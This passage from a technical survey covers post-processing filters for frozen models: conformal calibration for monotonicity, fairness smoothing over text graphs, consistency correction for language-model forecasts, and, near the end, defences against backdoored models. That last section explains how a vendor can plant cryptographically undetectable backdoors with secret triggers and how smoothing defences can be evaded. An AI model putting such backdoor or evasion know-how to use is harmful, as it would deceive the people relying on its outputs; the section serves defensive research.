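The last row is the monotone envelope of the intervals' lower ends. It falls outside a band's interval only if some lower band's interval lies entirely above that interval, so comparing the intervals in pairs is enough to decide whether a monotone function fits inside all of them.

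Two intervals are out of order exactly when the score drops by more than λ⁻ + λ⁺, so only the total width matters. Overman and colleagues use two separate numbers to allow for models that systematically over- or underestimate. But the trial never uses true outcomes, so it cannot detect such a bias, and the method divides the width between λ⁻ and λ⁺ arbitrarily.

### Choosing the width

Intervals that contain a monotone function everywhere must be as wide as the model's largest drop, and finding that drop could require looking up every input. The method instead allows a share α of trials to reject. It chooses the width by conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) for tuning a frozen model's outputs on held-out calibration data.

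The bank runs one trial for each of n calibration applicants. The loss is 1 if the trial rejects and 0 if it accepts, so the largest possible loss, B, is 1. If R is the average loss at a given width, the method chooses the smallest width for which

n/(n + 1) · R + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With n = 199 and α = 0.05, the condition becomes (rejections + 1)/200 ≤ 0.05, which allows at most nine rejections. The bank can therefore sort the 199 drops in score and use the tenth largest drop as the total width. This takes 398 lookups, however many other features the model has. With α = 0.01, the rule allows only one rejection. Below α = 0.005, no width satisfies it, and the method uses the widest interval the designer permits.

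The next applicant's trial then rejects with probability at most 5%. If this trial and the other 199 are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, its drop has a 10/200 chance of being among the ten largest of all 200. The drop can exceed the tenth largest of the other 199 only if it is among the ten largest of all 200.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the same bound for any loss that never increases with λ, the setting being tuned. If λ were chosen using all n + 1 points so that their average loss was at most α, the new point's expected loss would also be at most α, because it is equally likely to be any of those points. The new point's loss is unknown in practice, so the actual rule uses the worst case, B, in its place. The resulting λ is at least as large, so the loss is no higher. The proof also requires the loss to be at most α at the largest λ. For a score between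 0 and 1, a total width of 1 guarantees this.

Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when an interval misses the true outcome. Overman and colleagues' intervals don't guarantee coverage of the true outcome, but the bank can calibrate them without knowing who repaid.

### From the rejection rate to a monotone function

Overman and colleagues call the intervals ε-faraway if every monotone function falls outside them on more than a share ε of the inputs. Their main theorem assumes that the calibration points are independent draws from a distribution over finitely many inputs. If ρ(ε) > α, the method produces ε-faraway intervals with probability at most α/ρ(ε). This holds because the trial rejects such intervals with probability at least ρ(ε), while its overall rejection rate is at most α.

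For monotonicity, they claim a detection probability of ε². With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, the chance of ε-faraway intervals would be at most 20%. With the same α, the theorem would give no guarantee for ε below about 0.22.

However, the proof of the ε² bound has a gap. It picks one monotone function, shows that this function misses the intervals at both compared inputs with probability at least ε², and concludes that those two intervals are out of order, which does not follow. Suppose income is the only feature, and 100 equally common levels have scores 0.02, 0.01, 0.04, 0.03 and so on, with each pair of neighbours swapped. Every monotone function differs from this model on at least half the levels, but the trial rejects only 1% of the time, below the claimed minimum of 25%.

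A detection probability of ε/100 holds for 100 equally common levels. If a repair has to change more than 100ε outputs, at least 50ε violated pairs exist, no two of which share a level, and the trial draws each pair with probability 2/10,000. But ε/100 is never more than 0.01, so the theorem gives no guarantee at α = 0.05.

When the detection probability is too low, Overman and colleagues suggest running a batch of k trials per calibration point and rejecting if any trial rejects. With k = 10, the rejection rate in the swapped example rises from 1% to 9.6%, but 199 calibration points require 1,990 applicants. If 5% of batches are allowed to fail, single trials can have a rejection rate of only about 0.5%, so the bank is in effect using a stricter α with more data.

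The theorem has another weakness when there are many features. Overman and colleagues measure distance over a finite data set of real inputs. If no two applicants in it agree on every feature except income, monotonicity places no condition on any pair of them. Some monotone function then matches the raw model on the data set, so the model's distance is zero, even if the trial often rejects the model after swapping incomes.

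The bound on the rejection rate is more useful, and it doesn't depend on ρ. For a random applicant and a random substitute income, the two intervals are out of order with probability at most α.

### Experiments on monotonicity and concavity

Overman and colleagues tested the method on XGBoost models, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. They used 70% of each data set for training, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. For comparison, they trained a model under the monotonicity constraint on both the training and the calibration data. They wanted predictions to decrease with exhaust vacuum for the power plant, increase with shell weight for abalone, and increase with cement for concrete.

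| Data set | α | Total width | Rejection rate, before and after | Squared error, original | Squared error, adjusted | Squared error, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant (9,568 rows) | 0.1 | 1.27 | 75%, 10% | 10.19 | 10.47 | 16.21 |
| | 0.05 | 2.70 | 75%, 5% | 10.19 | 11.42 | 16.21 |
| | 0.01 | 5.72 | 75%, 1% | 10.19 | 14.46 | 16.21 |
| Abalone (4,177 rows) | 0.1 | 0.37 | 58%, 9% | 5.41 | 5.46 | 5.45 |
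| | 0.05 | 0.97 | 58%, 4% | 5.41 | 5.63 | 5.45 |
| | 0.01 | 2.54 | 58%, 1% | 5.41 | 6.67 | 5.45 |
| Concrete (1,030 rows) | 0.1 | 0.07 | 47%, 7% | 24.15 | 24.18 | 22.44 |
| | 0.05 | 0.56 | 47%, 4% | 24.15 | 24.37 | 22.44 |
| | 0.01 | 3.08 | 47%, 0.4% | 24.15 | 25.45 | 22.44 |

The rejection rates match the theory. At α = 0.1, the intervals are narrow compared with the models' typical errors, which are about 3.2, 2.3 and 4.9, so most of the drops are small. Stricter limits require wider intervals. For concrete, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the intervals 44 times as wide.

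The adjusted predictions beat the constrained model only on the power plant data, a result Overman and colleagues call fortuitous. A rejection rate of 75% means the original model's output usually rose with exhaust vacuum when the other features stayed fixed. The constraint opposed the main pattern the model had learned, which may explain why it reduced accuracy so much there. On the concrete data, the constrained model was more accurate than the original, but it also had more training data.

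The guarantee covers the intervals but not the adjusted predictions. Overman and colleagues choose a single number from each interval, moving from one end of the interval to the other as the constrained feature increases. For an increasing constraint, they subtract λ⁻ at the feature's lowest values and add λ⁺ at its highest. With λ⁻ = λ⁺ = 0.1, the five-band model's predictions become 0.1, 0.55, 0.4, 0.95, 0.8, which still contain both violations. The low rejection rates are for the intervals, so they do not show that the adjusted predictions are monotone.

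The same method works for other properties if a suitable trial exists. A function is concave in a feature if it never lies below the straight line between two of its points, as when each further unit adds less than the one before. The trial for concavity needs three lookups, one at the applicant's own value, one below it and one above it. When the goal was concavity in temperature on 8,760 rows of Seoul bike-sharing data, the rejection rate fell from 54% to 11%, 6% and 2% for the three values of α. The total widths were 41, 64 and 128, and the average absolute error rose from 94 to 100, 106 and 122.

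The experiments included no constrained model for comparison. The published algorithm also reverses the inequality. It rejects when the middle output lies too far above the line, which tests for convexity. The results are evidence about concavity only if the code used the correct inequality.

### When an average guarantee is enough

In the five-band example, an applicant's score still falls from 0.6 to 0.4 when they move from band 2 to band 3. The intervals contain a monotone function, but the filter does not return it. Computing that function would take as many lookups as computing the monotone envelope of the scores, and the bank could return the envelope instead.

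Serious violations can also go uncorrected. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to the lowest 99 of 100 equally common income levels and 0 to the highest. A trial rejects only if it draws the highest level exactly once, which happens about 2% of the time. With α = 0.05 and 199 calibration applicants, the chosen width is zero more than 99% of the time. When it is, the richest 1% still score 0, and their zero-width intervals don't reveal the violation.

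The permitted rejections can also all fall on one group. If 5% of applicants are self-employed, the model could rank incomes backwards for all of them and correctly for everyone else, and still meet the limit. The trial uses random incomes, but an applicant who can choose what to report may look for a pair of incomes that the model ranks backwards.

The 5% is also an average over calibration samples. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the expectation covers both the calibration data and the test point. Once the bank has fixed a width, the true rejection rate may be higher than 5%. With 199 calibration points and no ties among the drops, it exceeds 7% for about one calibration sample in ten.

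This is good enough for comparing vendors' models before buying one, or for estimating how large a model's typical violations are. A lender could also treat two applications as tied when their intervals overlap, if occasional mistakes are acceptable. To meet a rule that every pair of applications must satisfy, such as the requirement that Tan reads into US guidance, the lender instead needs one of the filters that return a monotone function.

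### Tuning with losses that can rise

Widening the intervals never puts them out of order, so the loss never increases with λ. This may not hold if the bank tunes something other than the width. For example, it could adjust the scores themselves and use a loss that counts both monotonicity violations and prediction errors. A stronger adjustment might reduce the violations but increase the errors.

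The selection rule can then choose a bad setting by luck. Suppose 1,000 settings each have a true failure rate of 10%, with independent failures, and one further setting never fails. Each bad setting has a 0.4% chance of passing, which requires nine or fewer failures on 199 points. But with 1,000 of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 98%. The rule takes the first that passes, so the next point fails with probability 9.8% instead of 5%.

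Angelopoulos and colleagues replace the loss at each setting with its monotone envelope, the highest loss at that setting or any larger one. This restores the guarantee, but the result can be very cautious if the loss rises at high settings.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, keep the original loss and bound the error from choosing among m settings. For independent calibration points, the expected loss is at most α + D, where

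D = B√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

With n = 199 and m = 100, D is about 0.13, so a target of 0.05 guarantees only that the expected loss is at most 0.18. With 10,000 points, D is 0.018, and the bank can keep its target of 0.05 by running the rule at 0.032, provided the last setting has an expected loss no higher than that. For this selection rule, no bound can shrink faster than √(ln m / n) in general. In an object-detection test, the original rule returned 5.1 objects per image on average, and its average loss exceeded the target in about 48% of random splits. The corrected rule returned 8.7 objects and exceeded the target in about 1% of splits, while the envelope returned 12.6 and exceeded it in about 2%.

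The excess is often much smaller in practice. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) bounds it by β, which measures how much the average loss at a point increases when the rule chooses its setting without that point. The bound also covers rules that tune several numbers at once. In an image-classification task with 1,000 calibration points, β was about 0.006, while Aldirawi and colleagues' D for the same n and m = 100 is 0.056. But Angelopoulos estimated β by resampling the calibration data and has no proof that the estimate is reliable.

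Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, apply these ideas to a filter that keeps an existing policy's decision unless switching to a fallback would reduce the estimated risk by more than a chosen threshold. Under some regularity conditions, the excess risk shrinks in proportion to log n / n. If the fallback can never cause the loss, the loss becomes monotone in the threshold again and the guarantee is exact. A bank could use referral to a human reviewer as such a fallback if it counts referrals as harmless. The filter limits the rate of bad decisions but doesn't put scores in order.

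None of this protects a bank whose applicants change after calibration, for example in a recession. Aldirawi and colleagues handle this by giving more weight to calibration points that resemble the new applicants. Their method requires the ratio of each kind of applicant's new probability to its old one, and if that ratio can reach W, the main error term D becomes W times as large.

### Why larger models can still violate the property

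Overman and colleagues also ask whether larger models and more data would make such corrections unnecessary. They assume that each training label is g(x) + h(x) plus random noise, where g has the desired property and h is a systematic error that breaks it. For example, hospitals that record outcomes differently could cause this error.

The analysis uses random feature models, two-layer networks whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the second layer. The functions g and h are polynomials, and h has the higher degree. In theory, with d input features, a model needs more than about d^k neurons to learn a polynomial of degree k. A medium-sized model can therefore learn g but not h, and adding the desired constraint during training would not change the model. A larger model learns h as well, and more data with the same error only makes it reproduce g + h more accurately.

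In a simulation, g was linear and h grew with the fourth power of one feature but affected only some of the training examples. A model with five neurons gave an increasing curve for that feature, while one with 5,000 did not.

The proof requires a large d, inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and an h strong enough that every model close to g + h violates the property. For the medium-sized model, it also requires h to be small and the property to still hold after small changes to g. Networks whose first layer is also trained may behave differently. The abstract's claim that pretrained models "will always require alignment techniques" goes well beyond this setting. The result supports a narrower claim, that a flexible model fitted to consistently wrong labels will learn the error and that more labels of the same kind will not remove it.

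## Scores for text: individual fairness and consistent forecasts

The filters described so far take lists of numbers, such as income and length of employment, for which "higher" and "closer" have clear meanings. Many frozen models instead score text, estimating how abusive a comment is, which job a biography describes, or how likely an event is. A Lipschitz bound on these scores requires a distance between texts, and monotonicity requires an order on them.

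Counting changed words is a poor way to measure the distance between texts. By that measure, "she repaid the loan" is closer to "she never repaid the loan" than to "the borrower has settled her debt". Fairness applications instead rely on people's judgments about which texts deserve similar scores, and forecasting applications use the logical order of the questions.

### Fairness as a Lipschitz condition

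Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define individual fairness as a Lipschitz condition. A classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes, and it is fair if

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for all people x and y.

Here d measures how different two people are for the task, and D measures how different their distributions are. If the only outcomes are approval and rejection, D can be the difference in approval probabilities. Two applicants at distance 0.05 may then differ by at most five percentage points in their chance of approval. Differential privacy is a special case with another choice of D, where data sets replace people and d is ε times the number of records that differ.

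The final decision has to be random for this to work. A bank that approves every applicant with a score above 0.5 approves one at 0.501 and rejects one at 0.499, even if the scores are Lipschitz.

Dwork and colleagues consider access to a suitable distance one of the hardest parts of their framework. They expect a regulator or a civil rights organization to propose it, and they want it to be public. *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* (2023) interprets their definition as implicitly leaving out sensitive features such as race or sex. The original paper is broader. It also allows adjusted distances, which it compares to adding points to disadvantaged students' test scores.

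### Smoothing scores over a graph

*Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) corrects a frozen model's scores for a batch of n texts. The filter requires the scores and a distance d that is small between texts that differ only in ways that should not matter.

To build such a distance for biographies, they swapped the names and gender pronouns in each one and treated the result as similar to the original. They then learned a distance that gives little weight to the differences between such pairs. This distance compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent texts internally. They took the embeddings from the model being corrected, which requires more than black-box access, but a public model's embeddings could be used instead.

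One way to correct the scores is to change them as little as possible, in total squared change, so that every pair of texts satisfies the Lipschitz bound. For 757 texts, that means 286,146 constraints. Petersen and colleagues replace these hard constraints with a penalty. They connect texts i and j with weight W_ij = e^(−θd²) if their distance d is below a threshold, and with weight 0 otherwise. If people have marked the similar pairs by hand, those pairs get weight 1. With f_i for the model's scores and g_i for the corrected ones, the filter minimizes

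Σ (g_i − f_i)² + λ Σ W_ij (g_i − g_j)²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs. A larger λ pulls connected scores closer together. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a system of linear equations with the solution

g = (I + λK)⁻¹ f.

The matrix K, called the graph Laplacian, has the total weight of each text's connections on its diagonal and −W_ij everywhere else.

Suppose a model rates how abusive three harmless comments are. Comment A mentions "my gay neighbour", comment B is the same but with "tall" for "gay", and comment C is a paraphrase of B. The graph connects A with B and B with C, both with weight 1. For λ = 1 and model scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4, the equations are

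2g_A − g_B = 0.8,
3g_B − g_A − g_C = 0.2,
2g_C − g_B = 0.4.

The solution is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. The table below compares it with the solutions for a larger penalty and for hard constraints that allow a difference of up to 0.1 for each connection.

| | A | B | C | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Penalty, λ = 3 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
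| Hard constraints | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

With λ = 1, the gap is still twice the limit. With λ = 3, it is within the limit for these scores, but if the model had returned 1, 0 and 0, the same λ would leave a gap of 0.175. The penalty can also shrink gaps that were already within the limit, whereas hard constraints leave those gaps unchanged.

Petersen and colleagues prove that as the batch grows and the neighbourhoods shrink at a suitable rate, the penalty approaches an average of the score's squared slope, with the slope measured under the fair distance. This is weaker than a Lipschitz bound, because an average can be small even if the score is very steep in a few places.

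### Tests on words, biographies and comments

The smallest test used a network that rates words as positive or negative. The batch contained 663 ordinary words and 94 first names, and the names should all get about the same rating. Hard constraints took seven minutes to compute, and accuracy was 89.4% at the strictness Petersen and colleagues examined. The penalty took less than a tenth of a second and could keep accuracy at 95%.

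At that setting, the penalized scores violated many of the hard constraints, but almost all the violations were between very different words, and none were between two names. Hard constraints on all pairs also limit how far apart the scores for "wonderful" and "dreadful" can be, which lowers accuracy without helping anyone. Applying them only to similar pairs might combine the strengths of both methods, but the experiments did not include this.

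The larger tests used BERT, a pretrained language model that Petersen and colleagues fine-tuned for each of two tasks: identifying a person's occupation from a biography and detecting toxic comments. For biographies, consistency is the share whose predicted label stays the same when names and pronouns are swapped. For comments, it is the share whose label stays the same whichever of 50 identity words, such as "gay" or "Muslim", they contain. SenSeI, an earlier method, fine-tunes the model itself for fairness.

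| | Biographies, accuracy | Biographies, consistency | Comments, accuracy | Comments, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.6% | 94.2% | 80.9% | 61.4% |
| Graph penalty | 83.0% | 98.6% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| Graph penalty, equal weight for rare and common texts | 83.4% | 98.8% | 80.3% | 84.4% |
| SenSeI | 84.3% | 97.7% | 79.1% | 77.3% |

The penalty improved consistency more than fine-tuning did and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. But the label of about one comment in six still depended on the identity word. The likely cause is the distance, which was based on only 25 of the 50 words and so may have missed connections for the rest. The penalty itself was probably large enough, because the λ of 30 used for comments would shrink the gaps between the outputs for 51 versions connected only to each other by a factor of more than 1,500.

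These results also depend on the batch, which contained all 50 altered versions of each comment that contained an identity word, so the filter could move their scores closer together. On a real website, each comment arrives by itself, without altered versions.

The filter could instead create the versions itself, look up all 50 and return their average. Whichever version a user submits, the filter averages the same 50 scores, so all versions get exactly the same result. This requires 50 lookups and a model that always gives the same text the same score. The guarantee covers every comment with one identity word from the list. A comment that mentions a man's husband without using any of those words isn't covered.

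### Scoring a new text

For a text x that was not in the batch, Petersen and colleagues keep the batch's corrected scores fixed and return

g(x) = (f(x) + λ Σ W_i g_i) / (1 + λ Σ W_i),

where W_i is the weight between x and text i of the batch. This takes one lookup. In the three-comment example with λ = 1, a new comment that is similar only to A and has a model score of 0.2 gets (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4. If it had been in the original batch, it would have got 0.35, and A's score would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.5.

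If a new text has no neighbours in the batch, the filter returns the model's score unchanged. Two such texts can be almost identical and still get very different scores, so the method has no Lipschitz guarantee over all texts. A designer who needs one could impose the hard constraints on the batch and use the Lipschitz extension from the first section for every other text, provided the distance obeys the triangle inequality. But the filter would then ignore the model's score for a new text and use only the text's distances from the batch.

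### Implication as an order

A language model can also forecast events by giving each question a probability. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out that if Argentina has a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, its chance of surviving the group stage must be at least 50%. If event A implies event B, B must be at least as likely as A, so consistent forecasts are monotone with respect to implication. Paraphrases imply each other, so they must get equal probabilities. But monotonicity alone does not make forecasts consistent. A model can satisfy it while giving each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, even though those probabilities add up to more than 100%.

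Fluri and colleagues tested whether forecasts from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were monotonic over time, rather than under logical implication. They asked for quantities in five different years, such as the men's 100-metre world record, which can only stay the same or improve. The forecasts were badly out of order for 42% of questions with GPT-3.5-turbo and 16% with GPT-4. Paraphrasing a question changed the probability by more than 0.2 in 31% of cases with GPT-3.5-turbo and 13% with GPT-4. Fewer than a fifth of these large changes came from the models' randomness, which remains even at the setting meant to remove it.

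In another experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it denied bail on the real criminal record but granted it on a worse one. The exact repairs from the first section can fix this, because each prompt describes only a few features. If a record contains only the number of earlier offences and whether the arrest was for a misdemeanour or a felony, a suspect arrested for a felony with five earlier offences has 12 records at least as mild, including the suspect's own. The filter can look up all 12 and deny bail if the model denies it for any of them. This applies the monotone envelope to denials and ensures that a worse record never turns a denial into bail.

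Open-ended questions do not form a grid like this. "A and B" implies A for every possible B, so computing the monotone envelope at A would take infinitely many lookups.

### Correcting a forecast with related questions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, instead use the model's forecasts on a few related questions. They treat these forecasts as prices in a betting market. If the prices are inconsistent, a trader can make a guaranteed profit by moving them to consistent values. The trader's profit on each question is the logarithm of the new probability of the actual outcome minus the logarithm of the old one. The corrected forecasts are the consistent prices that give the trader the highest guaranteed profit.

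The correction averages the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), of the two forecasts. If two paraphrases have forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4, both become 0.555, and the guaranteed profit is 0.095. The result is the same if the events are not equivalent but the one with 0.7 implies the one with 0.4. If the forecast for the implying event is already no higher than the other, neither changes. Isotonic regression does the same with ordinary averages.

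The filter, ArbitrageForecaster, answers a question in three steps:

1. A language model writes related questions, such as the negation or a paraphrase.
2. The base model forecasts the original question and the related ones.
3. The filter computes the consistent prices and returns the one for the original question.

It can apply several checks in turn, giving the running forecast more weight each time because that forecast already contains information from earlier lookups. Applying all ten checks that Paleka and colleagues define takes 49 model calls per question, 21 for forecasts and 28 to write the related questions.

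The results can still be inconsistent. Suppose the model gives a question 0.5, its paraphrase 0.6, and the paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7. The filter averages the first two to return about 0.55 for the original question, and the last two to return about 0.65 for the paraphrase. It computes each answer from a separate set of lookups, so it has the same weakness as the sampling filter in the first section.

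Applying the filter to its own output reduces the problem. After four rounds, the answer is an average of the log-odds of five successive paraphrases, weighted 1:4:6:4:1. The averages for a question and its paraphrase then share four of their five forecasts. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the answers converge for every question, the guaranteed profit shrinks to zero. However, the proof covers only the paraphrases that the filter writes, not those that users think of. With all ten checks, r rounds take 49^r calls, or about 5.8 million for four rounds, which Paleka and colleagues estimate would cost about $2,500 per question even with the cheap model GPT-4o-mini.

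They therefore tested only a few checks and did not use the implication check for correction. The table gives the share of question sets that GPT-4o-mini failed, before correction and after four rounds. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better.

| Check | Original | Corrected for negation | Corrected for paraphrase | Corrected for both |
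|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 9% | 44% | 6% |
| Paraphrase | 27% | 17% | 3% | 2% |
| Implication | 10% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| "A and B" against A and B separately | 20% | 65% | 12% | 39% |
| Conditional probability | 88% | 96% | 95% | 98% |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 |

Each correction reduced violations of the check it targeted. Violations of implication also became rarer, but correcting for negation more than tripled failures on "A and B". Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement on other checks or in accuracy. Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation. Large negation errors fell from 11% to 3% of cases, but large paraphrase errors rose from 13% to 17%.

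Part of the reason may be that the guaranteed profit applies to the whole set of questions, while the filter returns only one of the answers. Suppose the model gives an event 0.8 and its negation 0.6, and the correction changes these to 0.62 and 0.38. If the event happens, the two forecasts are better in total, but the one for the original question is worse. If a model is less accurate on negated questions, the correction would therefore often make its better answers worse. Consistency also requires no knowledge of the world, since a forecaster that always returns 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks.

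These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so the error rates may not apply to current models. But with any model, neither ArbitrageForecaster nor the graph penalty can rule out violations on new texts.

### Exact consistency on a fixed list

For a fixed list of questions with known implications, the monotone repairs from earlier sections guarantee that the forecasts respect those implications exactly. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.5 that an event will happen by the end of 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030. An event that happens by one deadline also happens by every later one, so the 2029 forecast should not be lower than the 2028 forecast. Isotonic regression changes both to 0.325.

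This correction can never make the total Brier score worse. An event that has happened by 2028 has also happened by 2029, so the outcomes are monotone, and isotonic regression never increases the squared error when the truth is monotone (see the section on fitted predictors). If the event happens in 2029, the squared errors of the two middle forecasts add up to 0.561 instead of 0.613. The same holds for any finite set of implications if the filter makes the smallest possible total squared change. Unlike ArbitrageForecaster, the filter returns all the corrected forecasts together, so every user sees answers from the same consistent set. The filter also has to store them, because a language model may give a different answer when asked again.

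The guarantee depends on the list of implications being correct. Paleka and colleagues use a language model to check how their questions relate, and small differences in wording can matter. The title of one example question asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but the question's detailed rules count any landing up to 31 December 2030. Going by the title, a yes would imply a landing by June 2030, but under the rules, a landing by June 2030 would imply a yes. A filter that relied on the title would therefore force the forecasts into the wrong order.

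## Filters for models that may contain a backdoor

The bank's vendor has so far made only honest mistakes, but a dishonest vendor could deliver a model that scores ordinary applicants accurately and also contains a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the output whenever the input carries a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a vendor who sells a "profile-cleaning" service to loan applicants. The vendor tells them how to alter the last digits of the amount they request so that the bank's model approves the loan.

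Testing a model cannot rule out a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a vendor can plant a backdoor in any model so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find an input where the altered model differs from the original, even with black-box access to both. The construction uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but infeasible to forge. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the result assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which is the minimal assumption of cryptography.

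For certain simple networks, a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. The vendor plants it by running the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampering only with the algorithm's random numbers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this result covers only single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution, which excludes ordinary pretrained models.

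Attackers who control only the labels of some training data are less able to hide a backdoor than attackers who can write to the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that any procedure that teaches a model the trigger rule through labels is also a method for learning that rule. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore rerun the procedure and recover the rule. In tests on four language models, the attacker and the defender both learned a rule based on one secret position, and neither learned a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem. This defence does not protect the bank, because its vendor delivers a finished model and can write to the weights directly. The bank also has no examples of triggers.

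### What a Lipschitz bound prevents

A filter can treat backdoored and clean models the same way, so it doesn't have to tell them apart as a detector does. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The Lipschitz filters in earlier sections work this way because their guarantees hold for every base model, including one with a backdoor.

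If the filtered score is L-Lipschitz, a trigger that moves the input by a distance r changes the score by at most L · r. With a limit of 0.01 per level, a trigger that moves three features by one level each can add at most 0.03. Without the filter, it could raise the score from 0 to 1. Monotonicity alone gives no such limit. Even if the score can never rise as the loan amount increases, asking for slightly less could still raise it from 0 to 1.

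The exact Lipschitz repair is impractical against a cryptographic backdoor because it would have to look up every neighbouring input. If every application has a trigger nearby, the backdoor stays hidden only when there are too many of these inputs to search. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues propose smoothing as a defence, which needs far fewer lookups, but they warn that the defender must know how large the triggers can be. A vendor who knows the noise level can design larger triggers, and the noise needed to neutralize those may make the model useless for everyone.

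A Lipschitz bound also limits only the difference between two outputs of the same filter, and both can be wrong. Suppose the vendor wants to favour one applicant. Each application has ten features with 100 levels each, and the smoothing noise moves each feature by at most five levels. All noisy copies of this application fall in a box of 11^10 inputs, about one in every 3.9 billion possible inputs. If the model returns 1 throughout the box, the applicant's smoothed score is 1. The Lipschitz bound still holds, because the smoothed scores rise gradually towards the applicant's input. A million random test inputs would have only a 0.03% chance of including one from the box.

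### Recovering an output from other inputs

The filters of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues evaluate the model at random inputs from the whole domain rather than near the query. An accurate model is probably right at these inputs, and the filters use a known rule about the true function to work out the answer at the query. The idea comes from 1980s research on programs that correct their own errors.

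Suppose the true function h is linear, so that h(x + r) = h(x) + h(r), and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101. Let h(x) = 3x. The vendor's model f is right everywhere except at x = 20, where it returns 7 instead of 60. On the query 20, the filter draws a random r and returns

f(20 + r) − f(r).

For r = 50, the filter looks up f(70) = 8 and f(50) = 49. The difference is −41, which equals 60 modulo 101. The filter has recovered the right answer without using the model's output at 20. It fails for only two of the 101 possible values of r, 0 and 20, because they make it look up the corrupted input.

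If 1% of the outputs are wrong, each of the two lookups is wrong with probability 1%, since r and x + r are both equally likely to be any input. So a trial fails with probability at most 2%, no matter which x the attacker chooses or which 1% of outputs the vendor corrupts. The filter repeats the trial with new values of r and returns the most common answer. With three trials, the probability that most of them fail is at most 0.12%. With 11 trials, or 22 lookups, that bound is about 3 in 100 million.

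A filter that queries the model only at x returns whatever the vendor planted there. With the filter described here, the vendor would have to corrupt a large share of all the model's outputs to control the answer at one input. The bank would notice that in an ordinary accuracy test.

### Local and global mitigation

This is an example of local mitigation, in which the filter receives one input and returns a corrected output. A global mitigator instead produces a whole clean model. In both cases, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require the result to be accurate and to be nearly the same whichever accurate model the vendor delivered. In their view, a backdoor is a malicious choice among the many models that are accurate on average. If all these models lead to nearly the same result, the choice gives the vendor almost no control over it.

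The correction must also take fewer resources than training a new model. Otherwise, a bank with enough data could discard the vendor's model and train its own.

Their global mitigator works for functions of n yes/no features, coded as 1 and −1. Every such function is a weighted sum of products of features, with one weight for each subset. The method assumes the true function is close to one whose weights are all either zero or at least τ in size. If the model is accurate enough, each of its weights is within τ/3 of that function's corresponding weight. The model's weights are then at most τ/3 in size where that function's weights are zero, and at least 2τ/3 elsewhere.

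The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the large weights using a number of lookups polynomial in n and 1/τ. A cut-off between τ/3 and 2τ/3 gives the same list of products for every sufficiently accurate model. The defender then discards the vendor's weights and estimates new ones from trusted data. The defender uses the vendor's model only to find which products matter, which is often the hard part of learning.

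The accuracy requirement is strict. For decision trees of depth at most four over 16 features, τ is 1/8, and the model may be wrong on at most one input in 9,216, or seven of the 65,536 possible inputs.

### Correlated sampling for real-valued features

The x + r trick fails for ordinary numbers. If incomes lie between 0 and 100, adding a random amount to an income of 90 often gives a value outside the range. Even when the result is in range, its distribution depends on the query, so the attacker can choose a query that makes the filter look up corrupted inputs.

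Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues solve this with correlated sampling. They assume inputs are spread evenly over a known convex region, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. For a query x, the filter works as follows.

1. It draws a random input y from the region and extends the line from x through y to the region's edge.
2. It draws a second input y′ on this line. If the line has length t, the probability that y′ lies within distance r of x is (r/t)^n, where n is the number of features.
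3. It looks up f(y) and f(y′) and extends the straight line through these two values back to x.

The filter repeats this many times and returns the median, which a minority of bad trials cannot move far.

The power n in the second step makes y′ as evenly spread over the region as y. Suppose there are ten features and the region is a ball centred on x. Only 0.1% of the ball's volume lies within half its radius of x. If the filter chose y′ evenly along the line, half of its choices would land there, and the vendor could control them by corrupting just that 0.1% of the inputs.

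If y and y′ are at distances a and b from x, the estimate is

(a · f(y′) − b · f(y)) / (a − b).

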